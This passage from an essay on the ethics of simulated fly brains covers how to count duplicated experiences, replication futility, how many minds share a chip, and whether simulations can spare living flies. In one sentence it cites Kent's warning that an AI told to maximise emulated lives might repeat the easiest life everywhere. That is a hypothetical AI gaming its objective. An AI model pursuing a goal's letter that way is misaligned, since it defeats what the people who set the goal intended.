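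The same problem arises on a smaller scale with flies. If one player presses a "burn" button that hurts a simulated fly, Unification implies that a second player who does exactly the same thing on another computer causes no further pain. Kanai and Ma side with Duplication, arguing that two physically separate systems with the right organisation are two instances of the process, just as two similar brains are not one person.

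If all million cards run in step, the total on the middle values is 22 people under Duplication and about 22 millionths of one person under Unification.

Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, separates the number of experiences from their value. He compares a computer emulating the rest of Alice's life a billion times with one emulating the lives of a billion different people once each, and finds it hard to escape the intuition that the billion different lives are better. Someone could agree that each copy of Alice has her own experiences and still think the copies add less value than new people would. Kent calls this view replication inferiority. On a stronger view, replication futility, the copies add no value.

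Kent's example involves good lives, and the intuition that identical copies count for less is much weaker for bad ones. A thousand identical copies of Alice in agony seem far worse than one, because each would be in pain even if the copies add no variety. The safest approach is therefore to count copies fully when they might be suffering, even if one gives them less weight when they might be happy.

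Repeated runs of a fly simulation often differ slightly. In Wang and colleagues' sugar experiment, random signals drive the sensory neurons, so the spikes come at slightly different times in each run unless the programmer reuses the random numbers. According to Unification, a thousand runs with the same random numbers would contain one experience, but using new numbers each time might create a thousand experiences.

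Kent argues that tiny differences like these shouldn't change the value of a life much. If identical copies add nothing, nearly identical ones should add very little. But this makes the view harder to accept, because it then applies to living animals too. Kent asks whether one worker ant's life is very different from another's. If it isn't, replication futility implies that a colony of thousands matters little more than a few ants, and that hurting a thousand similar worms is hardly worse than hurting one.

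Simulated flies are harder to count when several share a chip. Bostrom imagines taking a computer that runs a mind, slicing every wire lengthwise and putting insulation between the halves. He thinks one mind becomes two when the insulation goes in, because only then could each half respond differently if its inputs were different. By this test, two simulated flies with separate voltages on a graphics card count as two, even when both receive the same input. There is only one fly if the program calculates it once and shows the result on two screens.

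Shiller (2025) discusses a similar problem with chatbots in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*. Computers often interweave chatbots' calculations, so such a system might contain many minds or at most one, and Shiller sees no clear way to decide. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people can use these puzzles to argue against digital consciousness itself. That argument seems too quick, since Bostrom's slicing argument would apply equally well to any conscious system that could be divided gradually, including a brain.

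Researchers can avoid part of the problem without solving it. An exact repeat of a deterministic simulation gives the same result, so they learn nothing from it except that the program works. They could record any run that might involve suffering and replay the recording instead of running the simulation again.

### Millions of contented flies

If the suffering of simulated flies would be a reason not to run them, their happiness might be a reason to run them. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects demand, more than computing power, to limit the number of AI systems that people might see as having minds. The same is probably true of simulated flies, since few people have a reason to run a million of them other than to create happy flies.

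On the middle values, running these simulations to improve the world looks like a poor investment. If a card costs $300 and electricity is free, a million cards would cost $300 million and produce, at best, as much happiness as 22 people at their happiest. That is about $14 million per person. On the high values, the cost falls to about $27,000 per person, which might compete with some ways of helping people. On the low values, it is about $10 trillion per person.

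Nobody knows how to make a simulated fly happy, either. Modellers could stimulate its reward neurons, but in the simplest models this only briefly changes the activity of other neurons. Sebo says it is easy to create more living insects and much harder to ensure that their lives are good. A virtual fly, unlike a living one, need never starve or meet a predator. But if there were a 40% chance that the modellers had produced misery instead of equally strong happiness, the expected benefit would be four fifths lower than if happiness were certain. A mistake would also affect a million flies at once.

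Kent warns that an AI told to maximise the number of emulated lives might find the life that is easiest to emulate and run it everywhere. For flies, the easiest plan would be to repeat one pleasant second a million times. If replication futility is right, this would achieve hardly more than running it once. If every repeat counts in full, the modellers should go further and delete any neurons that aren't needed for the pleasure, leaving something that few people would recognise as a happy fly.

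Many people think there is a strong reason not to create a miserable being but little or no reason to create a happy one for its own sake. They could support precautions against suffering in simulations without feeling any duty to create large numbers of happy simulated flies.

### Sparing living flies

A better reason to run simulations is that they might replace experiments on living animals. Michigan Public (2024) reported that the model of the fly's visual system lets scientists test ideas on a computer before they spend weeks or months on experiments with flies. Using the middle values, an hour of possible suffering in a living fly counts as much as 200 hours in a current simulation, assuming the suffering would be equally intense. A simulation that spares one fly an hour-long experiment would therefore be worth running if it took less than 200 hours of simulated time.

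The simulations don't always reduce the number of flies researchers use. Shiu and colleagues, for example, tested their brain model's predictions on living flies. A good model can lead to more experiments by giving researchers more ideas worth testing. It saves flies only when researchers skip an experiment they would otherwise have done, because the model ruled out an idea or because they trust its prediction.

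Researchers can trust current models on some questions about motion vision and feeding, where the models work fairly well and there is little reason to expect them to suffer. Replacing experiments on injury, fear or stress would take a much more faithful model, which would also be more likely to suffer. If a faithful emulation has a 15% chance of being sentient and a living fly has a 30% chance, two hours in the emulation count as much as one hour in the living fly. Running a painful test on a thousand emulations to spare one fly would therefore probably make things worse, unless the biological view is correct and the emulations feel nothing.
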